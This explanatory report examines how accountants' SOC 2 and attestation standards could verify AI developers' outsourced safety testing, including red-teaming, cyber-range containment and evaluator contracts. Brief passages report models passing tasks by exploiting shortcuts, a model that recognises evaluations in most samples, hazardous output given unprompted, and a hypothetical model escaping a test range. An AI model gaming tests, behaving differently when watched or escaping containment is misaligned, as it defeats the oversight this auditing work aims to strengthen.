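# Auditing AI Developers' Safety Controls When the Testing Is Outsourced

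## Background: outsourced safety testing and the audits meant to check it

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, test their models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release. They do some of this testing themselves and hire outside firms for the rest. An outside firm might try to talk a model into helping with a biological weapon, measure how well it breaks into computer networks, or look for signs that it deceives its operators. The developer then cites the results to defend its decision to release the model.

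Regulators, customers and the public see little of that work, and developers have begun to promise a further check. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, pledging to use "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a phrase that appears in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. These are different jobs, since an evaluator tests the model, while an auditor examines whether the organisations that built and tested it did what they claim.

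A company that keeps its data on another firm's servers faces a similar problem, and it can ask that firm for a SOC 2 report. In the report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the firm's controls over security and, if the firm chooses, matters such as confidentiality and privacy. Whether such a report can provide assurance about a contractor's safety testing depends on how the parties divide the work and which claims about the testing a reader wants checked.

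### What developers outsource, and why

The most familiar form of outsourced safety testing is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. In its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a disclosure on the OECD's website, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o, its flagship model of 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages, and they had access to snapshots of the model for several months.

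Expert probing is a similar method. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), biology specialists working on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent received a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, however harmful. They worked through their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

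Dangerous-capability tests score what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, runs a virology test of 322 questions on practical laboratory work, such as isolating viruses and troubleshooting failed experiments. An unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0%, higher than every human specialist who had taken the test, according to SecureBio. SecureBio also questions models by hand. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, its biologists noted that the model, with the outer layer of safeguards off, occasionally provided hazardous material without being asked, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations.

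Cyber tests need more equipment than a quiz on virology. The evaluator builds a range, a simulated network with targets to attack, and gives the model tools and many steps in which to use them. Unlike the quiz, a cyber test also requires containment, the measures that keep the model inside the range.

Sometimes the developer runs the tests itself and asks outsiders only to critique them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to behave as badly as possible to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could repeat that experiment, so OpenAI showed outside assessors its methods and results and asked for recommendations. It then recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

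Developers say they outsource safety testing mainly for expertise, independence and capacity. OpenAI told the US standards institute NIST that no single organisation can easily hire world-class specialists in every field that bears on AI safety. Independence matters because a team that tests its own model may find what it expects to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) how outside firms provide extra staff during periods of intense testing or supply knowledge, some of it classified, that the developer lacks.

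Why a developer outsources a test matters to an auditor. If the contractor is repeating the developer's own test, the auditor can compare the two results. But a contractor hired for expertise the developer lacks may produce the only result, and the developer's staff may be poorly placed to notice if it is wrong.

### The chain of parties

A developer that wants to know whether its new model can attack corporate networks may hire a contracted evaluator, an outside firm that red-teams or measures models for developers, often on its own infrastructure. The evaluator may rent machines from a cloud provider and run its tests with someone else's software. These choices affect results. When METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, switched software frameworks, it re-evaluated models under the new setup and reported the change, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook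 for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

Outsourced testing can still depend partly on the developer, which may supply tools and guidance to the firms testing its models. OpenAI asks firms that test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, and sends them guidance on how to get the strongest performance. There are good technical reasons for this, because a poor setup makes a model look weaker than it is.

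Two auditing arrangements are easy to confuse. In the first, the evaluator hires an accountant to report on the evaluator's own controls and gives the report to all its clients. SOC 2 reports are normally produced this way. In the second, the developer hires an auditor to examine its whole safety programme. That programme includes the evaluator's work, so the auditor has to decide how much of that work to re-examine.

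The last party in the chain is the reader of the audit report, who may be a regulator, an insurer, a corporate customer, or a member of the public who sees a summary. Most of these readers have no contract with the evaluator and cannot ask for a test log. If a cloud supplier gets a network setting wrong, there are several parties between the supplier and the reader, and each may have relied on the previous one's description.

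### Four claims about an outsourced test

"An independent firm tested the model for cyber risk before release" is a typical sentence in a developer's safety documents. A reader may infer that the test took place, that it ran in the environment described, that it was good enough to find the danger, and that the developer acted on the result. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Whether the test was good enough is a question of scientific quality, which an accountant has no special authority to judge. The other three are largely questions about controls, meaning procedures and technical measures that either worked or failed.

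An auditor can most easily establish that a test took place, using contracts, dated logs and transcripts, and can check whether the developer has a procedure that blocks a release until every required test is complete. Someone must also establish which model the firm tested. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by an advocacy nonprofit, Google DeepMind acknowledged "very minor" fine-tuning changes between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that it tested and the one it released. The summary in the model card had not mentioned these changes.

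The environment covers the network the model could reach, the tools it had, which safeguards were on, and the computing budget. Accountants who audit ordinary IT systems will recognise much of this, since they routinely check access restrictions and records of configuration changes. Documents alone are not enough, because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, they describe a system's intended design, which may differ from how it operates. In one 2026 case that OpenAI disclosed, the cybersecurity evaluator Irregular intended to run its tests without internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the internet.

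Whether a test could have found the danger is harder, and complete records don't answer it. OpenAI collects several examples:

- METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget in a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the highest budget.
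- Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its deployment. It did not, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test.

Even with an accurate log, METR's first pass or a cyber run that stopped at 10 million tokens would have produced a misleading number. The Apollo result raises a different problem, because good behaviour from a model that suspects a test may be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A developer can still put controls around the scientific work, such as requiring a qualified person to read a sample of transcripts for shortcuts. An auditor can confirm that someone read them, but judging whether that person would have recognised a shortcut requires another expert.

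If a developer has a rule for responding to test results, its response leaves a record that an auditor can check. For example, an auditor could use OpenAI's record of accepted and rejected recommendations on gpt-oss to trace findings to decisions. Without a rule, there is nothing to audit. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed danger threshold to a decision about deployment. Results can also come too late to inform a decision. OpenAI told the institute that outside firms finished testing its latest model after the company had already deployed it broadly to its own staff, though the results were in time for the public release. Confirming that a developer followed its rule also does not show that the rule sets the threshold in the right place.

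### The auditor's vocabulary

Auditors give fixed meanings to words that AI companies use loosely. In auditing, a *control* is a procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a specified failure. A firewall rule that stops a model under test from reaching the internet is a control, and so is an engineer's weekly check that the rule is still active.

*Criteria* are the standards against which an auditor judges the subject of an audit. For SOC 2, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes them as the Trust Services Criteria. A criterion for AI testing might require that test machines connect only to destinations someone has approved in writing. The industry has not yet settled on criteria for the quality of a dangerous-capability test. The Frontier Model Forum reported in August 2025 that technical standards for such evaluations did not exist, and OpenAI's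 playbook of May 2026 still describes its recommendations as input to emerging standards. Without criteria, an accountant has nothing to judge a test against, which is a more basic obstacle than a lack of technical skill because the accountant could hire people with that skill.

*Management's assertion* is the audited organisation's own written statement about the subject of the audit. For example, an evaluator's executives might declare that every cyber test from January to June ran on an isolated network. An *attestation* is the independent accountant's formal opinion on the same subject, measured against the criteria. In this example, it would be an opinion on whether the isolation controls met the requirement over those six months. A developer that "attests" to its own safety in a blog post has made only an assertion.

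Attestations give one of two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion with high, though not absolute, confidence. To check network isolation, the accountant could inspect the settings behind a sample of test runs and try to connect to the internet from a test machine. For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less, mainly interviews and comparisons of records, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a material problem. Asking the engineers how they configure the network and reading the incident log might be enough. A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance, but only about the controls and criteria within its scope, so it gives no assurance about containment if containment was left out.

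Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a different scale for AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, which they equate with the best current practice, to AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out material deception by the audited company. Higher levels call for deeper access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and regard AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. The accountants' terms do not map onto this scale, because an examination can give reasonable assurance on a short list of controls without checking the rest of the developer's account. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means treating a check on one component as a check on the whole organisation.

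### What current contracts look like

Most terms of outsourced testing are private. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke contracts that outsiders rarely see and that let developers influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The fullest public comparison of companies' arrangements comes from the Future of Life Institute, which reads their safety documents and sends them a questionnaire. Five of the nine companies in its July 2026 edition completed the questionnaire. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that did not. The companies described their own arrangements in their answers, and some left questions blank.

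| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Payment | Deepest access reported | Published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, US and UK government institutes | Offers payment or usage credits to all; none contingent on results | Helpful-only model, with reasoning traces where testers need them | OpenAI has the final say on its own document; testers need approval to publish pre-release results |
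| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Pays for testers' time; not conditional on conclusions | Model with safety filters off | Google DeepMind writes a high-level summary and has the final say |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Pre-release versions, with full reasoning traces for alignment tests | Anthropic writes a summary; testers may publish after its review |
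| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight firms, among them Scale AI, Apollo Research, Irregular and Deloitte | Not stated | Helpful-only model | Publication terms not stated; Meta's document summarises Apollo's findings |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None commissioned | – | – | – |

For the four companies that did not reply, the institute found no public details of outside testing before release.

OpenAI is the most specific about money. It named METR and the two government institutes as free of financial ties. It listed Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio only among the firms without governance ties, which suggests that OpenAI pays them. SecureBio says it asks for funding on some engagements, refuses it on others, and discloses which is which. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but in a disclosure quoted by NPR, it said that access to unreleased models and free computing give it reason to stay on cordial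 terms with them. Philanthropy has filled part of the funding gap, but an article in Tech Policy Press argued that it is too unpredictable to sustain the field and proposed that developers pay into a common fund.

Meta's list includes Deloitte, which belongs to one of the largest accounting networks and which Meta engaged for work on biosecurity. If Meta also asked the firm to audit its safety controls, Deloitte could end up reviewing its own work.

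Outside testers get deeper access than ordinary customers, but it has clear limits. The questionnaire's two options above a helpful-only model were freedom to retrain the model and direct access to its internal workings. No company selected either. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all capped the number of queries. The longest continuous access OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported was two to three weeks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had recorded three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind's previous model in the index.

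OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio received four, NPR reported. The nonprofit narrowed its assessment to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, evaluators often need 20 business days or more. An auditor could verify that SecureBio had four days, but that would not show what it would have found with 20.

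Companies' disclosures were inconsistent between the two editions. Meta mentioned no outside testers for Llama 4 but named eight firms for Muse Spark. Z.ai had reported evaluations by a Chinese government-affiliated academy, then told the institute that it had commissioned none for its newer model. In 2025, xAI reported the longest access of any company, over five weeks with a helpful-only model, but named no testers. It did not reply in 2026. With only nine companies and voluntary answers, these changes are not good evidence of a trend.

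The developer mostly controls publication. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, a tester's findings on an unreleased model are OpenAI's confidential information, and the tester needs written approval to publish them. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy. METR, whose GPT-5 report went through this review, stated that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. SecureBio's published principles allow developers to mark business secrets for redaction but give them no authority to hide unfavourable results. The contract terms and these principles would conflict if OpenAI withheld approval for a finding that SecureBio thought the public should have, and neither document shows what would happen then.

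The same excerpts also make the contract's terms confidential and forbid the tester to disclose confidential material to others. Unless a clause outside the excerpts allows it, the tester would need OpenAI's consent to show its own auditor the agreement or the findings.

Checks on the developers' own evaluations are rarer still. The Future of Life Institute checks whether companies commission outside experts to verify the accuracy and integrity of their internal dangerous-capability tests, which is close to what an auditor would do. In July 2026, it found no mention of such a review for any of the nine companies' current models. OpenAI's 2025 consultation on gpt-oss came close, but it covered only one method on one model, and OpenAI decided which recommendations to accept.

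## What a SOC 2 report says about outsourced work

A developer that sells access to its models may already have a SOC 2 report to show its business customers. That report normally covers the product, including the servers, software and staff that handle customers' data. Whether it also includes any information about a contractor that tested the model depends on what the developer promised its customers and what it counted as part of the system.

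### The parts of the report

According to *What's New with SOC 2?*, a guide from the compliance software seller Secureframe, a SOC 2 report has four sections, usually in this order: the auditor's opinion, management's assertion, the system description, and the controls with the auditor's tests and results. The company can add an optional fifth section for material that the auditor does not examine, such as replies to the auditor's findings.

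The opening paragraph of the auditor's opinion sets the scope. When the Illinois Office of the Auditor General reported on the state's IT hosting services, it examined the responsible department's description of those services, the design of the controls, and whether the controls operated effectively from July 2021 to June 2022. This is a Type 2 report because it covers a period. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, so the auditor does not test whether they operated effectively over time.

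An auditor who finds no material problem gives a clean opinion, even if some controls failed in testing. Suppose a control failed in two of the 25 cases the auditor inspected, but another control did the same job. The auditor can still give a clean opinion, and the two failures appear only in the test results at the back of the report.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the rules for these reports, classifies SOC 2 as an "assertion-based examination" in its guide *SOC 2 reporting on an examination of controls at a service organization*. Management's assertion therefore limits what the auditor examines. If management asserts only that its chat product is secure, the auditor has no reason to check whether a cyber test ran on an isolated network.

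The system description is the longest section. Management writes it, and the auditor judges it, using the same benchmarks, which AICPA publishes as the *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025). There are nine. Two of them, which Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) picks out as new at the time, matter most for outsourced testing:

- The company must disclose its principal service commitments and system requirements. A service commitment is a promise about the service, such as encrypting stored files. A system requirement is a specification the system must meet for the company to keep its promises and obey the relevant laws.
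- The company must disclose significant system incidents. Secureframe lists what it must give for each one: the nature, timing, extent and outcome. The theft or unauthorised use of sensitive information points towards disclosure.

If a model escaped from a contractor's cyber range and reached a stranger's server, that would be a serious event. But if the escape involved no customer data and the product kept working, the developer could argue that it happened outside the system covered by the SOC 2 report and leave it out of the system description.

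The fourth section describes the auditor's tests and their results. A typical row might list a control (a security engineer approves each firewall change), the test (the auditor inspected 25 changes), and the result (the auditor found no exceptions). Auditors mainly test a control by asking staff about it, watching someone perform it, inspecting the records it leaves, or carrying it out themselves, which they call reperformance. Asking staff is the weakest method, and auditors are not supposed to rely on it alone.

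The wording of the control limits what the test can establish. If the control is "management reviews vendors annually", the auditor checks for an annual review, however shallow. The accounting firm EY warns in *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* that general wording may no longer suffice, such as a statement that the company performs an annual penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into its own systems) and fixes the problems found.

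Safety tests cluster around model releases, so a six-month report might cover a period in which the contractor ran no cyber tests and the isolation controls never operated. According to the audit firm Schellman, AICPA's 2022 guide requires the auditor to assess this situation, present it in the report and explain what it could mean for the opinion. A reader who wants assurance about a particular test therefore needs to check that the test falls inside the period and that the relevant controls operated.

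### Who sets the boundary and writes the controls

Management decides which system the auditor will examine, over which period, and against which of five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023) allows an examination to cover an entire organisation or one part of it, such as a subsidiary or division.

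These choices vary across published reports. ATPI (2025), a travel-management company, described its booking system and chose the security and availability criteria. ANS (2024), an IT provider, described its managed-service system and chose only security. Both companies have Type 2 SOC 2 reports, but only ATPI's covers availability, which would matter to a customer worried about outages.

Companies also write their own controls, which AICPA's criteria document does not define (Colby, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, 2023). Under each criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus", characteristics to consider when judging whether the controls are good enough. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls need not address every point, provided that the company and its auditor conclude that the controls materially meet the criterion.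 Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) recommends a layout that matches each control to its criterion but notes that AICPA does not require it.

An auditor can reject a description that omits or distorts something its readers need, and can find a control too weak to meet the criterion even if everyone follows it. But the auditor judges both the description and the control against the service commitments, which for an AI developer would ordinarily concern customers' data and access to the product. A boundary around the product and its supporting staff would then be reasonable, even though it excludes the research computers and the people who arrange pre-release tests.

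This flexibility is justified because a ten-person software company and a bank's data processor need different controls, and one fixed list would suit neither. But it also means that two clean opinions may be based on quite different work.

### The criteria closest to outsourced testing

Five of the security criteria are relevant to an outsourced cyber test. The third column lists evidence that would be normal in a product report. The last column lists an equivalent for a contractor's range, which an auditor would look for only if the range were in scope.

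| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence that normally satisfies it | Equivalent for a cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC9.2, vendor risk | Assess and manage risks from vendors and business partners | A vendor list ranked by risk, contracts, security questionnaires, yearly reviews of important vendors | A check of the contractor's isolation before it gets access to the model |
| CC4.1, monitoring | Evaluate whether controls exist and work | Internal audits, penetration-test reports, records of repairs | An independent attempt to get out of the range |
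| CC6.6, boundary protection | Protect against threats from outside the system | Firewall settings, network diagrams, extra login checks for remote staff | Settings that block unapproved traffic leaving the range |
| CC7.2, anomaly detection | Watch for signs of attack, disaster or error, and analyse them | Monitoring settings, and a sample of alerts with notes on who investigated | An alert when the model contacts an unapproved address, and proof that someone acted on it |
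| CC8.1, change management | Authorise, test and approve changes | Change tickets with test results and approvals | Approval of every change to the range's network, including changes between runs |

The developer's auditor is most likely to look at a contracted evaluator under the vendor risk criterion, where the usual evidence is paperwork. A developer could pass by sending the evaluator a questionnaire and filing its answer that all tests run offline. The auditor would have confirmed that the developer asked, but nobody would have checked whether the tests could reach the network.

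The boundary protection criterion, CC6.6, has a different weakness. It covers threats from outside the system, such as hackers, while containment has to stop something inside from getting out. A neighbouring criterion, CC6.7, covers information leaving the system, but it was written with data leaks in mind. A company can write a control on outgoing connections under either criterion, and many firewalls filter both ways. But an auditor could reasonably pass a network that keeps intruders out and lets its own machines connect to almost anything, since ordinary office networks work like that.

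Change management fits a range better. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses separation of duties (nobody approves or tests their own change) and accurate network diagrams. Both would help against the kind of misconfiguration that let models reach the internet from Irregular's tests, but only if the contractor treated a hurried adjustment during a test as a change that needs approval.

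### Vendor or subservice organization

A vendor is any outside firm that supplies a company with goods or services. AICPA calls a vendor a *subservice organization* only if its service is relevant to readers' understanding of the system and the company needs the vendor's controls, together with its own, to achieve its service commitments and system requirements. An office caterer doesn't qualify, but a cloud host usually does, because a developer that promises to protect customers' data relies on the host to keep intruders out of the building where the data is stored.

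In a SOC 2 report on an AI developer's product, a contracted evaluator counts as an ordinary vendor because the commitments the report covers don't depend on it. If the evaluator closed, the developer would lose its outside cyber tests, but it would still encrypt customers' files, limit which staff can open them, and restore the service after an outage. The evaluator's controls therefore need not appear in the report. The auditor would look at the developer's procedure for managing vendors, which might list the evaluator among many others.

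AICPA's definitions offer two arguments against this conclusion, but the scope of the report limits both. Service commitments include published statements as well as contracts, so a developer that publicly promises outside testing has arguably made one. System requirements include compliance with relevant laws, so a legal duty to test might count. However, BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* says the report addresses commitments and requirements under one or more of the trust services categories. The security category concerns the protection of the company's own information and systems, while a test of whether a model can attack other people's networks mainly protects those people.

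The case for including the contractor is stronger when it tests the product's own defences. For example, a red team might try to trick a chatbot into revealing another customer's files, which clearly bears on a security commitment. Companies can still treat the red team as a vendor, as they would a penetration tester, because the developer operates the control by ordering the test and fixing what it finds. In contrast, a contractor that monitors the product's network around the clock operates a control itself, and the developer might miss an attack without it.

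The argument therefore holds for an ordinary product report but not for every examination, because a firm's classification depends on the commitments being examined. A developer could ask an accountant to examine its pre-release testing against a commitment that no model under test will reach an unapproved system. Isolating the range would then be essential, and the firm operating it would be a subservice organization. The firm would not be one if the developer's own controls were enough to meet the commitment, for instance because all of the range's traffic had to pass through a gateway that the developer ran.

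Such an examination might not fit the SOC 2 format, which covers a service provided to customers. But the AICPA offers the criteria for use in attestation and consulting engagements generally, so an accountant could apply them in another kind of attestation.

### Carve-out, inclusive method and complementary controls

If a supplier counts as a subservice organization, the company's management chooses between two ways of reporting on it. Under the *carve-out method*, the description covers the supplier's service and the types of controls the company assumes the supplier has. The auditor tests how the company monitors the supplier, but does not test the supplier's controls. Under the *inclusive method*, the description includes the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them alongside the company's own.

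The inclusive method requires much more cooperation from the supplier, whose management has to provide its own written assertion and open its records and systems to another company's auditor. A large cloud host with thousands of customers has little reason to do that for each of them. An evaluator with a handful of clients could do it more easily, although it would need to protect its other clients' unreleased models from the auditor. The confidentiality terms in OpenAI's published contract excerpts would be less of an obstacle here than when a tester hires its own auditor, because the developer commissions the audit and can give consent.

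A carve-out report assumes that the supplier has certain controls in place, called *complementary subservice organization controls*. In the opinion, the auditor concludes that the developer's controls can meet the criteria if these assumed controls also work, and states that the examination did not cover them.

Customers have a similar list, called *complementary user entity controls*. A software company might assume that each customer closes the accounts of staff who leave. In a report on a contracted evaluator, the developer is the customer, and the list might require it to:

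- supply the correct version of the model;
- approve the list of addresses the model may contact;
- revoke the evaluator's access when the test ends.

If the developer neglects one of these controls, the test can fail even though the evaluator's clean report is accurate. A reader therefore has to compare the two reports and check that each control assumed in one is tested in the other. The chain can involve more than two companies. An evaluator that rents cloud machines will probably carve out the cloud host, so a developer that carves out the evaluator also relies on assumptions about the host.

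### One cyber test under four set-ups

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to measure a new model's hacking ability over two weeks in March. The developer hosts the model, and the contractor runs the cyber range on rented cloud machines. A firewall rule is supposed to confine the model's tools to the range. On the third day, an engineer loosens the rule to download some software and forgets to restore it, so the model can reach the internet until the test ends. The SOC 2 reports are all Type 2 and cover the calendar year.

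For the second and third set-ups, assume that the developer has made containment a commitment, since otherwise the contractor would be only a vendor.

| Set-up | What the auditor tests | What a clean opinion does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor only | The developer's procedure for choosing and reviewing vendors, usually on a sample | Whether the range was isolated, and possibly whether the developer ever reviewed this contractor |
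| Carve-out | The developer's own controls, including how it monitors the contractor | Whether the contractor's assumed isolation controls existed or worked |
| Inclusive | The developer's controls and the contractor's relevant controls, such as firewall settings, alerts and change approvals | Changes outside the auditor's sample, and the cloud host if the report carves it out |
| Separate SOC 2 report on the contractor | The controls that the contractor put in scope | Anything the contractor left out of scope, and whether the developer did its own part |

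In the vendor-only case, the auditor has almost no chance of finding the fault. The developer may have a signed contract that requires isolation and a questionnaire in which the contractor confirms it. Both could be genuine. The final report might not mention the contractor, so a reader would not know to ask about it.

With a carve-out, the description would at least state that the developer assumes its contractor isolates the range. Whether anyone finds the open firewall depends on how the developer monitors the contractor. If the developer only collects a yearly letter of confirmation, the auditor can verify only that the letter arrived. If the developer requires the connection logs after each test and has an engineer read them, the auditor can check those reviews, and the engineer should have noticed the traffic in March. The carve-out method permits either arrangement, so a reader has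 to read the control's wording to learn which one the developer used.

With the inclusive method, the audit covers the contractor's firewall, but the auditor may still miss the mistake because sampling is much better at finding repeated mistakes than single ones. Suppose the contractor changed its firewall 40 times during the year and the auditor inspects ten of those changes at random. If only one change was faulty, the auditor has a 25% chance of picking it. If engineers made the same mistake in four changes, the chance of picking at least one is about 70%.

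The source of the list of 40 also matters. An engineer in a hurry may not have filed a change ticket, and a sample of tickets could then never include the fault. A log generated by the firewall would include it. The auditor could also try to connect to the internet from inside the range, but an attempt in November would reveal little about March if someone had since restored the rule. For a single high-stakes test, an auditor would do better to examine every network change during those two weeks than to sample the year.

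A separate report on the contractor can involve the same detailed work, and the contractor can give it to all its clients. But here the contractor decides which systems the report covers. It might include the portal where clients download results and the storage for confidential files, but exclude the range. That report would be useful to a client worried about leaks but useless for assessing containment. The report may also not cover the date of the test. If its period ended in December and the test ran in March, the contractor may offer a "bridge letter", in which management states, without testing by an auditor, that nothing important has changed since.

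The developer can file the contractor's report as evidence for its vendor-risk control, and its own auditor may be able to use the report too, subject to separate rules on relying on other auditors' work. The developer's and contractor's reports together can cover more than either alone, but only if the range is inside the contractor's boundary and the developer carries out the controls that the contractor assumed it would.

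In all four set-ups, the auditor could also give a clean opinion on a cyber test that was too easy to reveal the danger, because none of the five criteria specifies how hard the test must be.

### Where the criteria stand on AI

Auditors currently use criteria from 2017, with points of focus that AICPA revised in 2022. In late October 2026, AICPA proposed the first substantive rewrite since then. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), written for Secureframe, describes the changes. The proposal would keep the five categories but reduce the number of criteria from 61 to 50, mostly by merging security criteria, which would go from 33 to 20.

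The draft addresses AI only in points of focus, under criteria that also cover other matters. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), these points cover how a company governs its AI, monitors its models, manages training data, discloses AI-generated output, and handles the risks of automated decisions. They also cover two kinds of attack, manipulating a model through its prompts and corrupting the data it learns from (data poisoning). Fitzgerald cites one analysis that found AI language in 17 of the 50 proposed criteria.

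These additions would make auditors ask more about AI, especially at companies that build it into their products. But points of focus remain optional, so developers would not have to adopt any particular control. The listed subjects also do not include testing for dangerous capabilities or containing a model during testing. The closest is model monitoring, which a company could satisfy by tracking how its released product behaves. Fitzgerald reports that AICPA is still developing guidance on how to apply the criteria to AI components.

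The proposed vendor criterion is more relevant to outsourced testing. It would add one point of focus on assessing subservice organizations and another on evaluating third-party components, including AI models and their APIs. The first would help with a contracted evaluator only if the developer had already classified it as a subservice organization. The second covers what a company builds into its system, not a firm that examines the system from outside. A developer could therefore follow both and still treat its evaluator as an ordinary vendor.

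The numbering would also change. CC8.1, now the criterion for change management, would cover vendor management, while change management would move to CC7 and grow from one criterion to three. To avoid mistakes, anyone comparing an old report with a new one would need to check which edition of the criteria each report uses.

AICPA is taking comments on the proposed criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Most reports covering tests in 2026 and 2027 will therefore use the present criteria. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, also reports a joint certification by AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, outside the SOC 2 format, for business risks from AI systems.

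A second consultation, on the rules for the system description, may matter more for outsourced tests. These rules determine what a company must disclose about its suppliers. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported in November 2026 that AICPA wants comments on them. If the rules required developers to list every contractor with access to an unreleased model, the description would include evaluators even if they were classed only as vendors. The auditor would still not test the evaluators' controls, but readers would know which evaluators to ask for a report.

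## When an auditor may rely on a contractor's description of its controls

When a developer's auditor asks a contracted evaluator how it keeps models inside the test environment, the evaluator will usually send a document, such as a completed questionnaire, a few pages on network design, or a SOC 2 report. The auditor can use any of these as evidence, but some only help plan the audit, while others can support an opinion.

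### Which standards bind the auditor

An accountant who gives a formal opinion on safety testing in the United States would follow AICPA's attestation (AT-C) standards. These standards cover subjects other than historical financial statements, such as the controls over a system's security (Journal of Accountancy, 2016). AT-C 105 applies to every attestation. The accountant also follows AT-C 205 to examine management's assertion, as in a SOC 2 report, or AT-C 206 for a direct examination, in which the accountant measures the subject itself.

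These standards bind accountants who accept such an engagement. A research nonprofit could inspect a developer's controls and call the result an audit without following those standards. The White House accord appears to permit this, because it allows an evaluator in place of an auditor.

Auditors of financial statements have long faced a similar problem, which other standards address. If a company pays another firm to run its payroll, the company's auditor has to decide how far to trust that firm's controls. AICPA's AU-C 402 covers this decision. For listed companies, the rules are in *AS 2601*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of their auditors. An international standard, ISAE 3402, governs the accountant who reports on the payroll firm's controls. When AICPA proposed separate rules for the client's auditor and the provider's auditor, GAO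 (2009), the US government's audit office, supported the change because it made each job clearer.

None of these payroll rules binds an accountant who examines red-teaming. AS 2601 applies when a provider's work affects its client's transactions, accounting records or financial reporting, and a cyber test ordinarily affects none of these. The financial-audit rules on experts are also only analogies, both for experts the auditor hires (AU-C 620 and the PCAOB's AS 1210) and for experts the company hires (an appendix to the PCAOB's AS 1105).

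Among the binding standards, AT-C 105 has sections on using another practitioner's work and on specialists, according to the practitioner's guide *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements*. An accountant would start there, but the PCAOB standards are a useful model because they explain step by step how an auditor should weigh what a provider says about itself.

### A description is a claim

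PCAOB's *AT Section 101* defines an assertion as any declaration about whether a subject meets the chosen criteria. It can be a narrative description rather than a signed letter from executives. If an evaluator writes that all its cyber ranges are offline, the auditor has a claim to test, even if an accountant helped write it. Under AS 2601, a provider stays responsible for the statements in its description even if its own auditor prepared the text.

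The PCAOB gives an example of a description that is only partly true. A provider states that it uses passwords to prevent unauthorised access to its system, but the auditor finds that two applications require them and two others do not. An evaluator could make the same mistake by stating that its ranges block all outgoing traffic when only the newest one does.

The PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. An evaluator independent of the developer is such a source when it reports on the developer's model, but not when it reports that its own range was offline. The auditor has no more reason to accept that report than to accept a developer's statement about its own servers.

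A clean record doesn't prove the contractor's claim either. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, auditors may not infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. They have to test the control itself. Similarly, a model might stay inside a test range with an open firewall because its task gave it no reason to leave.

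### The order of evidence

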